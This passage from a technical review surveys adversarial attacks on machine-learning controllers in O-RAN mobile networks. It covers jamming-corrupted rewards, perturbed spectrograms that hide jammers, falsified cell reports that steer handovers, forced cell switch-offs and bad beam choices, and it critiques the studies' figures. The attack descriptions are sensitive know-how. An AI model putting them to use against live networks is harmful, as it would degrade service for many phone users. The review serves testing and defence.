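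These recovery times overstate the lasting harm. Shi and colleagues counted the controller as recovered when its average reward over the previous 1,000 slots returned to normal. Even a controller that recovered instantly could need close to 1,000 slots to meet this test, because the average would still include slots from the attack. After the strongest attack, the harm therefore lasted nearer to 1,000 slots than 2,000, or about a quarter of a second at 0.23 milliseconds per slot. A controller that updates once a second could take far longer to collect the same number of corrections.

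They also tested several defences. One stops updating the table when the average reward drops by 10 percent. Another chooses randomly among actions with similar values, which makes the controller harder to predict. A third has devices send their failure messages on unjammed blocks, so the jammer cannot tell whether it succeeded. In a smaller system with five blocks, combining the defences reduced the total loss of reward after the attack from 418 to 321 when the attacker jammed two blocks. With one jammed block, the loss rose slightly, from 253 to 267. Stopping the updates could also prevent the controller from adapting when a genuine change in traffic lowers the reward.

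In April 2026, *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* applied a similar attack to a controller whose reward includes a penalty for every broken guarantee. The broadband slice needs 5 of the 11 blocks, the low-latency slice needs 3 and the sensor slice needs 1. The attacker can jam up to 5 blocks. The jammer learned to target the low-latency and sensor slices together, because they need only 4 blocks, and largely spared broadband, which would have taken all 5. Both targeted slices had severe and lasting violations of their guarantees.

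Once the attack stopped, the violations declined and the controller's reward returned to that of a controller that had never been attacked. Broadband recovered fastest. The low-latency slice took longer, partly because the study counts its guarantee as met only if the network serves 95 percent of the requests made in the last 20 slots. The slice makes about eight requests in that time, so a single failure lowers the share to 88 percent and breaks the guarantee until the failure leaves the 20-slot window.

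The three slices together need 9 blocks and the base station has 11, so the controller never has to choose between them. Most of the violations during the attack therefore probably come from the jamming, and would also occur under a fixed rule that serves every active slice. A tester can measure the effect of the corrupted reward by running the same jamming against a copy of the controller with learning switched off. If the learning controller performs worse than the copy after the jamming stops, its updates caused the difference.

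## Testing interference detection and cell switch-off

A scheduler or slice allocator chooses among many ways of dividing a resource. Other controllers are classifiers, which sort each input into one of a few categories, and the surrounding software carries out a fixed radio action for each category. An interference detector detects whether a jammer is present, and the base station changes its modulation accordingly. An energy-saving application determines whether the network needs a cell, and the network turns the cell on or off.

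Much of the evidence from real radio equipment comes from tests of interference detectors because these tests are easy to run. They need only one phone, one base station and one jammer, and the experimenters know when the jammer is on because they control it. Handover is harder to test because it requires several cells and a moving phone, and it is often unclear which cell would have been best.

### From a simulated network to real radio signals

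*Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023) describes the first laboratory attack on an xApp. The xApp, an interference detector, ran in a laboratory RIC, while MATLAB simulated the base station, the users and the jammer. It used an image-recognition network to classify scalograms, which are images of how a signal's frequencies change over time. The base station chose a lower modulation if the xApp detected a chirp (interference that sweeps across frequencies) and changed frequency if it detected a steady tone. To attack the detector, a malicious xApp with full knowledge of the model altered the scalograms in the shared database.

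On the simulated signals, PGD with ε = 0.04 lowered the detector's accuracy from 99.9 percent to zero. FGSM lowered it to about 33 percent, which is what guessing among three categories would give. The network's average capacity fell. The network also lost more bits per symbol, because the detector often reported a chirp and the base station applied the wrong remedy.

In 2024, Chiejina and colleagues replaced the simulated network with software-defined radios, general-purpose radio hardware that a computer controls. A phone sent uplink traffic over a 5 MHz channel for three minutes, and a jammer transmitted during the second half. One version of the detector read a spectrogram, here a 128 × 128-pixel greyscale image showing 10 milliseconds of signal. The other read 15 successive samples of four performance counters: signal quality, data rate, block error rate, and the modulation and coding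 setting.

The attacker again had full knowledge of the model. At ε = 0.1, accuracy fell from 98 percent to zero for the spectrogram version and from 97.9 to 3.7 percent for the counter version. Chiejina and colleagues plotted the resulting loss of throughput and rise in block errors but gave no summary figures. They attribute the spectrogram version's greater damage to its larger input, which has 16,384 values compared with the counter version's 60. This fits the earlier argument that many small changes add up.

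The counter version also has a feedback loop that a test on recorded data would miss. When the detector overlooks a jammer, the base station sends at its highest setting and more blocks fail. The block error rate is one of the detector's inputs, so the next reading contains stronger evidence of the jammer, and the attacker has to hide that too. The spectrogram version gets no direct feedback from failed blocks.

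Chiejina and colleagues used high jammer power so that a missed detection would clearly reduce performance. This limits what the experiment can prove, because a weaker jammer might do little harm even if the detector missed it.

### The size of a successful change

Gajjar and colleagues built a similar testbed in 2025 for their black-box attack, which uses surrogate models. They also barred the attacker from seeing the training data or querying the detector. The table gives the detector's accuracy on altered spectrograms. In the first two rows, the surrogate has the same architecture as the detector and agrees with it on 98.9 percent of inputs, so these rows come close to a white-box attack.

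| Surrogate and perturbation | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, computed for each image | 0.548 | 0.220 | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Same architecture, universal | 0.948 | 0.902 | 0.729 | 0.603 | 0.358 |
| DenseNet, computed for each image | 0.918 | 0.872 | 0.662 | 0.398 | 0.221 |
| DenseNet, universal | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.892 | 0.745 | 0.373 |

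The last row is the most realistic for an xApp, since an attacker without the model's details also has too little time to compute a new perturbation for each image. The detector still classifies 994 of 1,000 images correctly at ε = 0.05 and 988 at ε = 0.1. Its accuracy drops to 0.373 only at ε = 0.5, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to half the range between darkest and brightest. The universal perturbation doesn't use all of that budget. Its average distance is 0.159, on a scale where shifting every pixel by 0.05 gives about 0.05, but roughly a sixth of the range is still not a small change.

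Interpolating between the columns, we estimate that the detector is wrong half the time at a budget of about 0.06 in the first row, 0.38 in the second, 0.26 in the third and 0.43 in the last. An attacker fast enough to treat each image separately therefore needs more than four times the budget when the architecture is hidden, but hiding it makes little difference against a universal perturbation.

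Gajjar and colleagues also called their results comparable to those of the white-box attack from 2024, with a gap of only 0.09 in ε. But that gap is large, since Chiejina and colleagues needed a total budget of just 0.1 to bring their detector to zero accuracy. Results for the ResNet surrogate also contradict Gajjar and colleagues' claim that universal perturbations beat individual ones of similar average distance for every surrogate they copied from the detector. Individual perturbations with an average distance of 0.100 lowered accuracy to 0.707, while a universal one with a distance of 0.168 lowered it only to 0.764.

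A malicious application with write access can still do harm. The detector in these experiments used whatever image was in the database, so only the researchers' own rules kept ε small. An attacker could replace the new spectrogram with an old, jammer-free one, which requires no surrogate model or gradient. A tester should include this replay as a baseline. If it hides the jammer as well as the perturbations do, restricting write access will help more than making the model more robust. The results at ε = 0.05 and 0.1 matter most where the operator already rejects replayed or grossly altered data.

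Testers should record the share of jammed images that a detector misses, because accuracy alone does not show it. Gajjar and colleagues consider a detector useless at 50 percent accuracy, since guessing would do as well. If half the test images contain a jammer, a detector that always reports "no interference" also scores 50 percent, but it misses every jammer.

Gajjar and colleagues measured the effect on the network by sending uplink traffic while a jammer was transmitting. With the universal perturbation, the detector missed the interference, the base station kept a fixed modulation and coding setting, throughput fell and block errors rose. Perturbations computed for each image did less harm because many arrived too late. The paper again gives these results as curves, without the ε used, so it is unclear whether ε = 0.1 would have degraded the phone's connection at all. They used the MobileNet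 surrogate for its speed, which is irrelevant for a perturbation computed in advance. The DenseNet version was stronger at ε = 0.5, so the test may not show the worst case at that ε.

### Which wrong verdict does the harm

In both testbeds, the base station adapts its modulation after a detection, so an attacker wants the detector to miss jammers. *Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks* (Hoffmann, Kulacz and colleagues, 2026) uses a different response. Its base station normally adapts its modulation, and a detection caps the modulation and coding setting at a very robust level, such as 2, compared with about 27 on the unjammed link.

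Their detector is a fixed rule, which reports a jammer when the average block error rate over recent transmissions exceeds a threshold. In a laboratory test with pulsed interference, ordinary adaptation reacted slowly and kept the setting near 27 for most of the attack. With the cap, the share of blocks that arrived on the first attempt rose from 62 to 94 percent, and the average number of attempts per block fell from 1.610 to 1.084. (The abstract reports a reduction of about 67.3 percent, which appears to be the share of attempts that remained. Attempts fell by 33 percent and repeats by 86 percent.)

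Adaptive modulation is thus not always a safe response, contrary to the assumption behind the 2024 and 2025 experiments, and a tester should vary the jammer's timing as well as its power. The cap also means that a false alarm can greatly reduce the data rate, since a setting of 2 carries less than a tenth as much data per symbol as a setting of 27. An attacker could cause false alarms without a jammer by making successful blocks look like failures. A phone can do this only for its own traffic, but an application that alters the stored reports could slow down many phones.

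Learned detectors can also fail when nobody alters their inputs. *O-RAN-Native Jamming Detection Under Network Heterogeneity* (Gopal, Cintrón and Rouil, 2026) compared ten learned models with a statistical method on about 25 hours of 5G testbed recordings. The statistical method flags readings far from the recent median, sudden jumps and missing signal measurements. On the hardest recording, where jamming bursts varied in length, the best conventional machine-learning model detected 29 percent of the jammed samples and the best deep-learning model detected 47 percent. Both had trained on an earlier part of the same recording. The statistical method detected 96 percent without labelled data, but it raised more false alarms.

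Training on the other seven recordings greatly improved the learned models' average scores. The comparison means that unfamiliar jamming patterns belong in a tester's clean runs. Without them, the tester may blame an attack for errors the detector would have made anyway, and may overlook an attacker who evades detection just by changing the timing of the jamming.

### Turning off cells that people are using

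Operators often install two layers of cells. Coverage cells use lower frequencies, reach far and stay on. Capacity cells use higher frequencies and add data rate in busy places, so operators can switch them off to save energy when traffic is low. *Quantifying the Energy-Saving and QoS Trade-Off in Traffic Offloading* (2026) calculated that 64 cells in a real 4G and 5G network, about a third of the total, could have stayed off for a week.

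The standard procedure without machine learning compares a cell's load with a threshold. According to 3GPP's *Rel 18 CR TS28.310 Correction of Capacity Booster Cell State*, the management system may request that a capacity cell save energy when its traffic falls below the threshold, and the cell may first hand its users over to neighbours. Rimedo Labs' *Cell ON/OFF Switching rApp* describes a commercial application that switches a cell off once it is empty and back on when the coverage layer approaches congestion.

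Gajjar and colleagues attacked a learned rApp for the same task. The rApp reads the share of resource blocks in use in one coverage cell, its two capacity cells and the neighbouring cells. Its six possible outputs are to turn on or turn off the first capacity cell, the second or both. They trained and attacked the model on 40 days of load data from a city's mobile network, recorded every 15 minutes. The attack used a universal perturbation that pushes the model towards one chosen output. The table gives the percentage of inputs for which the model produced that output.

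| Attacker's model | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 8.8 | 18.7 | 41.2 | 52.4 | 78.6 |
| MobileNet surrogate | 1.2 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 20.9 | 68.8 |
| DenseNet surrogate | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 32.4 |

At ε = 0.5, the best surrogate came within 10 percentage points of the white-box attack. If the model's scale runs from 0 to 100 percent load, a perturbation of that size can make a cell at 80 percent load appear to be at 30. At ε = 0.05, the white-box attack succeeded on fewer than one input in ten.

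A larger budget doesn't always help a surrogate-based attack. DenseNet's success rate fell to zero at ε = 0.2, which Gajjar and colleagues attribute to clipping, which keeps perturbed values within the permitted range. The best surrogate also changed with the budget. It was DenseNet at 0.05 and 0.3, MobileNet at 0.1 and 0.5, and ResNet at 0.2. An attacker who can't query the rApp would have to choose a surrogate before seeing the results, so the 68.8 percent figure is partly due to picking the best one afterward.

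These success rates cover all hours of the day. An attack that makes the rApp turn off a nearly empty cell at 3 a.m. counts as a success if the model would otherwise have chosen another output, but hardly anyone would notice. Loads are higher at peak time, so the attacker probably needs a larger change to make the cell look idle. A tester should calculate the success rate separately for busy hours and count how many phones each wrong decision affects.

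To measure the harm, Gajjar and colleagues emulated three coverage cells and six capacity cells. Each coverage cell had 10 phones, while the number in the capacity cells varied between 0 and 55. When the attack turned off two of the six capacity cells at peak time, downlink throughput dropped sharply. The paper shows the drop only as a curve and again doesn't give the ε. The emulation therefore demonstrates how losing two cells affects a busy network, but not how large a perturbation is needed to switch them off at that hour.

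### Congestion or a coverage hole

The phones in the emulation kept their connection because the coverage cell spanned the area of the capacity cells, but that cell became congested. Suppose each of three cells can deliver 360 Mbit/s, the coverage cell serves 10 phones, and the two capacity cells serve 40 each. Phones on the coverage cell get 36 Mbit/s each and the others get 9. With both capacity cells off, all 90 phones share 360 Mbit/s and get 4 each. The phones that started on the coverage cell lose the most, although the attacker did nothing to their cell.

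Switching off a capacity cell would leave a coverage hole if the cell served places that the coverage cell doesn't reach, such as a basement or the far end of a street. iTecSpec's *Specification level requirements*, a copy of 3GPP's text, distinguishes capacity cells that lie fully within the area of other cells from those only partly within it. If the coverage cell reaches 34 of a capacity cell's 40 phones, wrongly switching off the capacity cell moves 34 phones to a busier cell and leaves 6 without service. The tester should count those six phones as having zero throughput, because an average over connected phones would leave them out.

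Turning off the coverage cell could open a much larger coverage hole. The rApp that Gajjar and colleagues attacked can't do this, because none of its outputs applies to a coverage cell. *HAPS as a Hypercell* (2026) proposes turning off both layers while a high-altitude platform provides the coverage. A controller that can do this needs a separate test of whether the platform's signal reaches every place the ground cells serve, including indoors.

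As with jamming detection, the result under attack has to be compared with the mistakes the model makes without an attack. *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints* (Reiss, Catalan-Cid and colleagues, 2026) describes a switch-off model trained on data from 70 5G cells of a European operator. It defines an outage decision as turning off a cell that should have stayed on to provide a required data rate. The operator can limit outage decisions to 3, 5 or 10 percent of the cases in which the cell should have stayed on. In a week of new data with no attacker, the model stayed close to these limits but exceeded several of them.

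The model outputs the probability that a cell has to stay on, and the controller turns the cell off only if this probability is below a threshold. For a guaranteed 10 Mbit/s and a 5 percent limit, the threshold is about 0.2. If a perturbation lowers the probability for a busy cell from 0.9 to 0.3, a controller with the common default threshold of 0.5 turns the cell off, but one with a threshold of 0.2 leaves it on. The tester therefore has to use the threshold the operator will use in the live network, and repeat the test if the operator later raises it to save more energy.

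## Testing handover and traffic steering

An energy-saving rApp changes which cells are available, and handover and traffic-steering controllers decide which of them serves each device. *Dual-Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Handover Optimization* (Salvatori and Vannella, 2026) divides learned controllers into two kinds. Some tune the settings of the ordinary handover rule, such as its margin and delay, and leave each decision to the rule. Others pick the serving cell directly from radio measurements.

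Both detailed attack studies concern controllers that pick the cell directly. Balakrishnan and colleagues attacked an xApp that scores whole arrangements of cells and devices. Aizikovich and colleagues attacked a chain of xApps that forecasts the service a device would get from each neighbouring cell.

### Scoring a whole neighbourhood

The strongest-signal rule assigns each phone to a cell independently of the others. The xApp that Balakrishnan and colleagues attacked represents part of the network as a graph, in which each cell and each device is a point. Lines connect each device to the cell that serves it and nearby cells to each other. When a phone requests a handover, the xApp builds the graph around that phone. It also checks whether to move other devices near the edges of their cells, since moving one may free capacity. Devices with a strong signal keep their current cell.

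A graph neural network then computes a single score, Q(G), for the graph G. Each point starts with the sums of link capacities and data rates that the xApp calculates from the RSRP reports. In each of the neural network's two layers, every point combines its values with those of the points it is joined to, so information can travel across two lines. The neural network then merges the values of all points into the score.

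To place a device, the xApp adds each possible connection to the graph in turn, scores the result and keeps the connection with the highest score. With three unplaced devices and four cells in reach of each, it compares 12 graphs, then 8, then 4. Each placement changes the load used in later comparisons, so one early mistake can affect several devices.

The xApp learned its scores by reinforcement learning. The reward for adding a connection is

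r = U(Gₜ) − U(Gₜ₋₁) + (λ/N) Σᵢ minⱼ c(i, j)

U is the network's total throughput, N is the number of cells, and c(i, j) is the estimated capacity of the link between cell i and device j. The difference in U rewards increases in throughput. The last term averages the capacity of each cell's weakest link across all cells, which discourages the xApp from leaving any device with a very poor link. λ sets the weight of this term.

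Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the xApp on five simulated layouts, each with 6 cells and 50 devices. Without an attack, its coverage rate was about 0.31 Gbit/s, 54 percent higher than the strongest-signal rule's 0.20 Gbit/s.

### Crowding devices into one cell

The attack uses PGD to make the xApp send as many devices as possible to a chosen large cell. The last column of the table, calculated from the reported percentages, compares the attacked xApp with the undisturbed strongest-signal rule.

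| What the attacker changes | Loss of coverage rate | Compared with the undisturbed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 54% higher |
| Model inputs, by about 6% of their range | 48% | 20% lower |
| All RSRP values, by up to 9 dB, white-box | 13% | 34% higher |
| All RSRP values, by up to 9 dB, surrogate model | 10% | 39% higher |
| RSRP values of 10 devices, by up to 20 dB | 15% | 31% higher |
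| RSRP values of 20 devices, by up to 20 dB | 22% | 20% higher |

Only the direct attack on the model's inputs makes the learned controller worse than the simple rule. One reason may be that this attacker can edit the inputs of each candidate graph separately. They can make the network look healthy in the graph that contains the connection they want and poor in all the others, even though every candidate describes the same radio conditions. An attacker who distorts RSRP must use the same readings for every candidate.

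In Balakrishnan and colleagues' threat model, the direct attack also requires control of the xApp, which would let the attacker order bad handovers without perturbing the model's inputs. The 48 percent loss is therefore better evidence of how sensitive the model is than of how much damage the perturbation would add.

The results for 10 and 20 devices are closer to what a local transmitter might achieve, but the perturbation budget is large. If each reading can move by 20 dB in either direction, the gap between two cells can change by 40 dB, enough to reverse the order of most pairs of cells that a phone can receive. The loss grows more slowly than the number of affected devices. Distorting the readings from 10 devices lowers the coverage rate by 15 percent, and distorting those from another 10 lowers it by only 7 percentage points more.

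The xApp's total capacity barely changed under attack, so an operator who watches only total throughput could miss the problem. But the simulation always shares out each cell's full capacity, and real users don't always want more data. If a cell can deliver 300 Mbit/s and has only two devices left, each streaming a video at 10 Mbit/s, 280 Mbit/s goes unused while users of the crowded cell wait, so total throughput would fall. Whether or not throughput falls, the number of devices on each cell would reveal the crowding, and operators normally record it.

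The comparison between the xApp and the strongest-signal rule is uneven because the rule faced only random noise, which raised its coverage rate. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that the strongest RSRP attacks erase almost all of the xApp's advantage. But the largest loss they report for these attacks is about 25 percent, which would leave the xApp about 15 percent above the undisturbed rule. The rule's improvement under random noise therefore probably explains part of the shrinking gap.

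### A cell that falsifies its own reports

In some shared networks, one operator's customers can use another operator's cells, and their own operator pays for the service. The operator of a cell then has a financial reason to attract devices that other cells would serve better. Aizikovich and colleagues developed an attack that does this, called APATE.

The target is the traffic-steering software of the O-RAN Software Community, an open-source project that develops reference software for O-RAN. The steering decision passes through four xApps:

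1. A monitoring xApp writes the telemetry from cells and devices to the RIC's database.
2. An anomaly-detection xApp looks for devices with unusually poor service and sends a list of them to the steering xApp. In Aizikovich and colleagues' set-up it runs every 10 milliseconds.
3. A prediction xApp forecasts the service that each listed device would get from its current cell and from each neighbour.
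4. The steering xApp compares the forecasts and orders a handover if a neighbour is better by more than a set threshold.

The operator sets the threshold in a policy sent over the A1 interface. O-RAN Software Community's *User's Guide* gives 5 percent as an example. With that threshold, a phone moves if the forecast is 18 Mbit/s for its current cell and 20 Mbit/s for a neighbour, because the current cell is 10 percent worse. If the forecast for the current cell were 19.5 Mbit/s, it would be only 2.5 percent worse and the phone would stay.

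APATE has three stages. The malicious cell first trains a surrogate of the prediction model, which requires knowing what kind of steering the network uses. It then searches for a small change to its own reports that makes the surrogate forecast better service than the cell can provide. Aizikovich and colleagues sorted the forecasts into poor, average, good and excellent and used HopSkipJump, a search method that needs only the final category. In the last stage, the cell sends the altered reports as ordinary telemetry. When a nearby device appears on the list of devices with poor service, the prediction xApp overestimates the malicious cell's service and the steering xApp moves the device there.

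The prediction xApp fits a separate model for each neighbouring cell, which predicts the next values as a weighted sum of recent ones. If the fitting data include the malicious cell's reports, the attack changes the model's weights as well as its input. The attack would then be partly a poisoning attack, and a test on a model with fixed weights would not measure the effect of the poisoning.

Aizikovich and colleagues connected the O-RAN software to a simulator with 6 cells and 50 randomly moving devices. Each handover order changed the simulated network, which then produced the next reports. The table shows the average number of devices on each cell. Cell 5 was malicious in both scenarios, and cell 1 was also malicious in the scenario with two attackers.

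| Cell | One attacker: normal | One attacker: attack | Two attackers: normal | Two attackers: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.14 | 8.81 | 8.97 | 13.83 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 4.27 | 3.73 |
| 3 | 14.01 | 14.31 | 6.82 | 5.55 |
| 4 | 4.59 | 3.83 | 11.04 | 8.45 |
| 5 | 4.27 | 10.61 | 4.56 | 11.21 |
| 6 | 14.34 | 8.21 | 14.34 | 7.23 |

With one attacker, cell 5 served on average about 2.5 times as many devices as normal. The paper describes this as a "248.5% greater" allocation, but 248.5 percent is the ratio of the two averages, so the increase is 148.5 percent. Cell 6's average fell by 43 percent, or 6.13 devices, which nearly matches cell 5's gain of 6.34.

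The averages don't show how the attack worked over time. Cell 5 had between one and seven devices in the normal run and between seven and 14 under attack. Both runs started from the same conditions, so cell 5 evidently began each with seven devices, the only count in both ranges. It lost most of them in the normal run but kept or replaced them under attack and gained more. By the same reasoning, cell 6 began with ten devices. It grew to as many as 19 in the normal run but never exceeded ten under attack. Much of its apparent loss is therefore devices it would have gained without the attack.

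The paper reports only one normal run and one attacked run for each scenario. It also doesn't give the size of the changes to the reports, so it doesn't show that a small perturbation was necessary or sufficient. A useful baseline would be a cell that crudely exaggerates its throughput, without a surrogate model or a search. If that cell attracts as many devices, the weakness is the reliance on cells' own reports, and a more robust prediction model may not help much. Aizikovich and colleagues also built MARRS, a detector for manipulated reports.

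### When exaggeration gains almost nothing

A cell that misreports its signal does not always attract more users. In *Feasible but Not Safe*, Zafari, Mohammadi and Swindlehurst (2026) simulated a system with 8 access points (small radio sites), 10 users and 4 objects that the network tracks by their radio echoes. Several access points can serve one user together. A graph neural network uses each access point's report to decide which access points serve which users, imitating the solutions of an exact but slow optimiser.

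When one malicious access point multiplied its reported signal values by up to 32, the number of users it served rose by at most 0.2, and for one position only from 1.57 to 1.60. Zafari and colleagues suggest that this is because the model rescales each access point's values relative to that access point's own range, which largely cancels the multiplication. The contrast with APATE suggests that the result depends on how a controller processes a report, so a tester can't assume that either outcome applies to another model.

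The malicious access point could sabotage the controller's plans more easily than it could attract users. A plan is invalid if, for example, it assigns an access point more links than its radio hardware can handle or serves two users together who interfere with each other. Without an attack, 73 percent of plans were invalid. The share rose to 84 percent when the malicious access point understated the interference between users, and to 96 percent when it falsified its tracking data instead. Because the share was high even without an attack, a network could not use this controller without a step that repairs its plans. The harm to users therefore depends on the repaired plans.

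### Hysteresis and time-to-trigger

Hysteresis and time-to-trigger are the names of the margin and the delay in the ordinary handover rule. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Driven Multi-Modal Adaptive Handover Control Optimization for O-RAN*, write the condition for moving from cell A to cell B as

r_B + CIO > r_A + Hys

where r is the RSRP, Hys the hysteresis and CIO an offset that the operator can set to make a particular cell more or less attractive. All the terms are in decibels or, for RSRP, dBm.

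The phone also smooths its measurements before it checks the condition. itecspec's *5.5 Measurements*, a copy of 3GPP's text, gives the formula

Fₙ = (1 − a)Fₙ₋₁ + aMₙ, with a = 1/2^(k/4)

Mₙ is the newest measurement, Fₙ is the smoothed value, and k is a setting the network chooses. If k is 0, a is 1 and there is no smoothing. If k is 4, a is one half, so the smoothed value moves halfway to each new measurement. The phone sends its report only after the condition has held for every smoothed value during the time-to-trigger.

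Suppose a phone receives its own cell at −95 dBm and a neighbour at −97 dBm, with a hysteresis of 3 dB, a filter coefficient k of 4 and no offset. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 3 dB can change the gap from −2 to +4 dB. The smoothed gap is then 1 dB after one altered measurement, 2.5 dB after two and 3.25 dB after three. If measurements arrive every 200 milliseconds and the time-to-trigger is 320 milliseconds, the smoothed gap must still exceed 3 dB at the fourth measurement. Altering up to three consecutive measurements therefore doesn't trigger a handover, but 3 dB shifts are large enough to trigger one if the attack lasts longer.

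This protection depends on where the false value enters. The phone does the smoothing and runs the timer, so a transmitter that distorts the phone's measurements has to overcome both. A malicious application that changes a value in the RIC's database acts after both steps, and a phone that sends false reports can skip them. In the last two cases, only a margin or timer in the controller would help, and it would only delay an attacker who falsifies every report, as the malicious cell in APATE can.

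Hysteresis can also prolong the harm. If the attack in the example succeeds, the phone moves to the neighbouring cell at −97 dBm. When the attack stops, the old cell is 2 dB stronger, but switching back requires a 3 dB margin, so the phone stays where it is.

A long time-to-trigger is similarly vulnerable to an attacker who wants to delay a handover. Every smoothed value has to meet the condition, so the attacker only needs to push one below the margin before the timer runs out. With measurements every 200 milliseconds, the attacker has to spoil every second smoothed value if the time-to-trigger is 320 milliseconds, but only every seventh if it is 1,280. A tester should therefore try attacks that delay necessary handovers as well as attacks that cause unnecessary ones.

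Balakrishnan and colleagues and Aizikovich and colleagues don't mention hysteresis or time-to-trigger. The graph xApp picks the connection with the highest score, however small its lead. The steering threshold that APATE had to overcome works like hysteresis, but the paper doesn't give its value, and the policy template in O-RAN Software Community's *Traffic Steering Flows* sets it to 0 by default. The guide to the steering xApp doesn't describe a timer. A margin and a timer would probably reduce the effect of small or brief perturbations on both controllers. They would be less effective against APATE if its false reports raise the forecast by a whole category, because the difference between average and excellent service is likely to exceed a threshold of 5 percent.

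### Evidence on damping from ordinary signal changes

Two studies from 2026 show how much these settings can matter, though neither included an attacker. In *Cyber-Physical RSI for AI-RAN*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used real radio equipment and weakened the signal for about 1.2 seconds at a time. They counted how often a phone switched to another cell and back within a window of about 17 seconds. With a time-to-trigger of 320 milliseconds, the phone did this two or three times. In the paired comparisons, raising the time-to-trigger to 512 milliseconds reduced the count from three to one, and raising it to 1,280 milliseconds reduced the count from three to zero. Raising the hysteresis from 1 dB to 2 or 3 dB did not reduce the count.

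The longest setting worked because it outlasted the disturbance, as Wu and colleagues point out. An attacker who kept up the same change for 1.4 seconds could get past it. The hysteresis may have failed because the signal dropped by much more than 3 dB, which would make every margin they tried too small. The study has only 12 short runs, and the count in the six runs with standard settings already varied between two and three, so it is weak evidence for anything but the large effect of the longest delay.

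A longer delay also has a drawback that this experiment didn't measure. At 36 km/h, raising the time-to-trigger from 320 to 1,280 milliseconds keeps the bus on the old cell for another 9.6 metres. That could be enough to lose the connection if the bus has just turned a corner.

Wadud and colleagues compared four controllers in a simulation with 100 users, from pedestrians to trains and drones. The ordinary handover rule caused no ping-pong handovers, which they attribute to its hysteresis and time-to-trigger. A learned controller that reacted to momentary signal values had a ping-pong rate of 12.6 percent, and a load-balancing method had a rate of 11.3 percent. Their own design, which also caused none, uses an rApp to forecast each user's position and signal and rank the possible cells. An xApp then combines the ranking with live measurements before it orders a handover. Average throughput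 did not differ clearly among the four.

The result suggests that replacing the ordinary rule with a model can unintentionally remove a protection. A learned controller that already switches back and forth without an attack may also need only a small perturbation to do so more often, but the simulation doesn't test this. Forecasting gives attackers more inputs to target, because the rApp relies on speed, acceleration and position as well as RSRP. A tester would have to add these inputs to the threat model and check who can falsify them.

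### Handover failures under attack

Research on learned mobility control is moving towards realistic radio data. *Meta-Learning-Based Handover Management in NextG O-RAN* (2025) tests a controller that handles traditional and conditional handovers. In a conditional handover, the network prepares a target cell and the phone moves when a set condition is met. One test uses 73,303 signal measurements covering 100 cells. Another varies the signal quality between 0 and 30 dB every ten time steps. This tests the controller under demanding, unstable conditions, but not against an attacker, who would choose the changes according to the controller's decisions.

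None of the three attack studies above counted failed handovers. Wadud and colleagues report a "handover rate" that they also call a failure rate, and their description of the ranking contradicts their figures. Their results therefore don't provide a reliable no-attack baseline.

False measurements can cause handover failures under the ordinary rule. *Bridging the Security Gap* (2025) describes a known attack in which a fake base station imitates a real cell. The phone measures the fake cell, reports it over its encrypted connection and receives an order to move there. Its attempts to connect then fail, and while it keeps trying, the network can't reach it with calls or messages. A learned controller that relies on the same report could order the same handover, but it might avoid doing so if, for example, it also accounts for earlier failed handovers to that cell.

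A simulator that models the connection attempt as well as the choice of cell can compare the learned controller with the ordinary rule under the same false measurements. The learned controller should be tested with and without the operator's intended margin and delay. Counting failures per phone per hour and measuring the time each phone spends without service would show whether the learned controller adds risk beyond that of the ordinary rule.

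## Testing beam selection and channel feedback

After a handover controller chooses a cell for a phone, the base station must choose a direction for the signal. A learned beam predictor can pick one beam from a fixed set. Alternatively, a learned channel-feedback model can give the base station a description of the radio channel, from which the station calculates a beam.

### Predicting a beam from a few measurements

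Millimetre-wave signals, at about 30 to 300 GHz, weaken quickly with distance and hardly penetrate walls. Base stations compensate by concentrating the energy in narrow beams, but a beam pointed the wrong way delivers very little. The phone on the bus would cross a beam three degrees wide in about half a second.

The simplest way to find the right beam is to try them all. *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) simulates a base station in downtown Boston with 32 antennas and 128 narrow beams. A full sweep takes 128 measurements, and each new sweep repeats them all. The paper's model predicts the strongest narrow beam from the received power on a few wider ones. The paper reports 89.8 percent less sweeping, which works out to about 13 measurements.

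A few measurements can be enough to choose a beam because the received powers of different beams are related. A phone that receives two neighbouring wide beams equally well is probably between them, and a model can also learn how particular buildings reflect the signal. Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems*, say that training usually takes 100,000 to a million samples, and they generated much of their data in a digital replica of the site.

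### Forcing a bad beam

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) attacked a predictor that a phone runs when it first connects to a cell. The base station is in the middle of a 50 by 50 metre area and has 24 beams, each about 15 degrees wide. The phone measures 12 of them, and a neural network scores all 24. The simulation covered a million phone positions, all with a direct line of sight.

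Their untargeted attack follows the gradient away from the correct beam and searches for the smallest step that makes the model choose any other beam. The k-worst attack instead pushes the model towards the weakest of the 24 beams. If that fails, it targets the second weakest, and so on for up to k beams. Kim and colleagues set k to 4, 8 and 12.

The loss in data rate depends on how much weaker the wrong beam is. Suppose the best beam has a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, which gives a rate of 6.66 bit/s/Hz by the Shannon formula. If the attack moves the phone to a neighbouring beam that is 3 dB weaker, the rate falls by 15 percent to 5.68 bit/s/Hz. On a beam that is 25 dB weaker, it falls by 94 percent to 0.40 bit/s/Hz.

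Kim and colleagues compared both attacks with random noise at the same perturbation-to-signal ratio. Between −40 and −20 dB, where the perturbation has 0.01 to 1 percent of the signal's power, the untargeted attack lowered accuracy far more than noise did. Above that range, the two had similar effects. In the k-worst test, a prediction counted as correct if it avoided the k worst beams. Under noise, this accuracy levelled off at around 50 percent. For k = 12, choosing at random among the 24 beams would give the same result. The paper plots accuracy but not data rates, so its claim of a notable loss of data rate is an inference.

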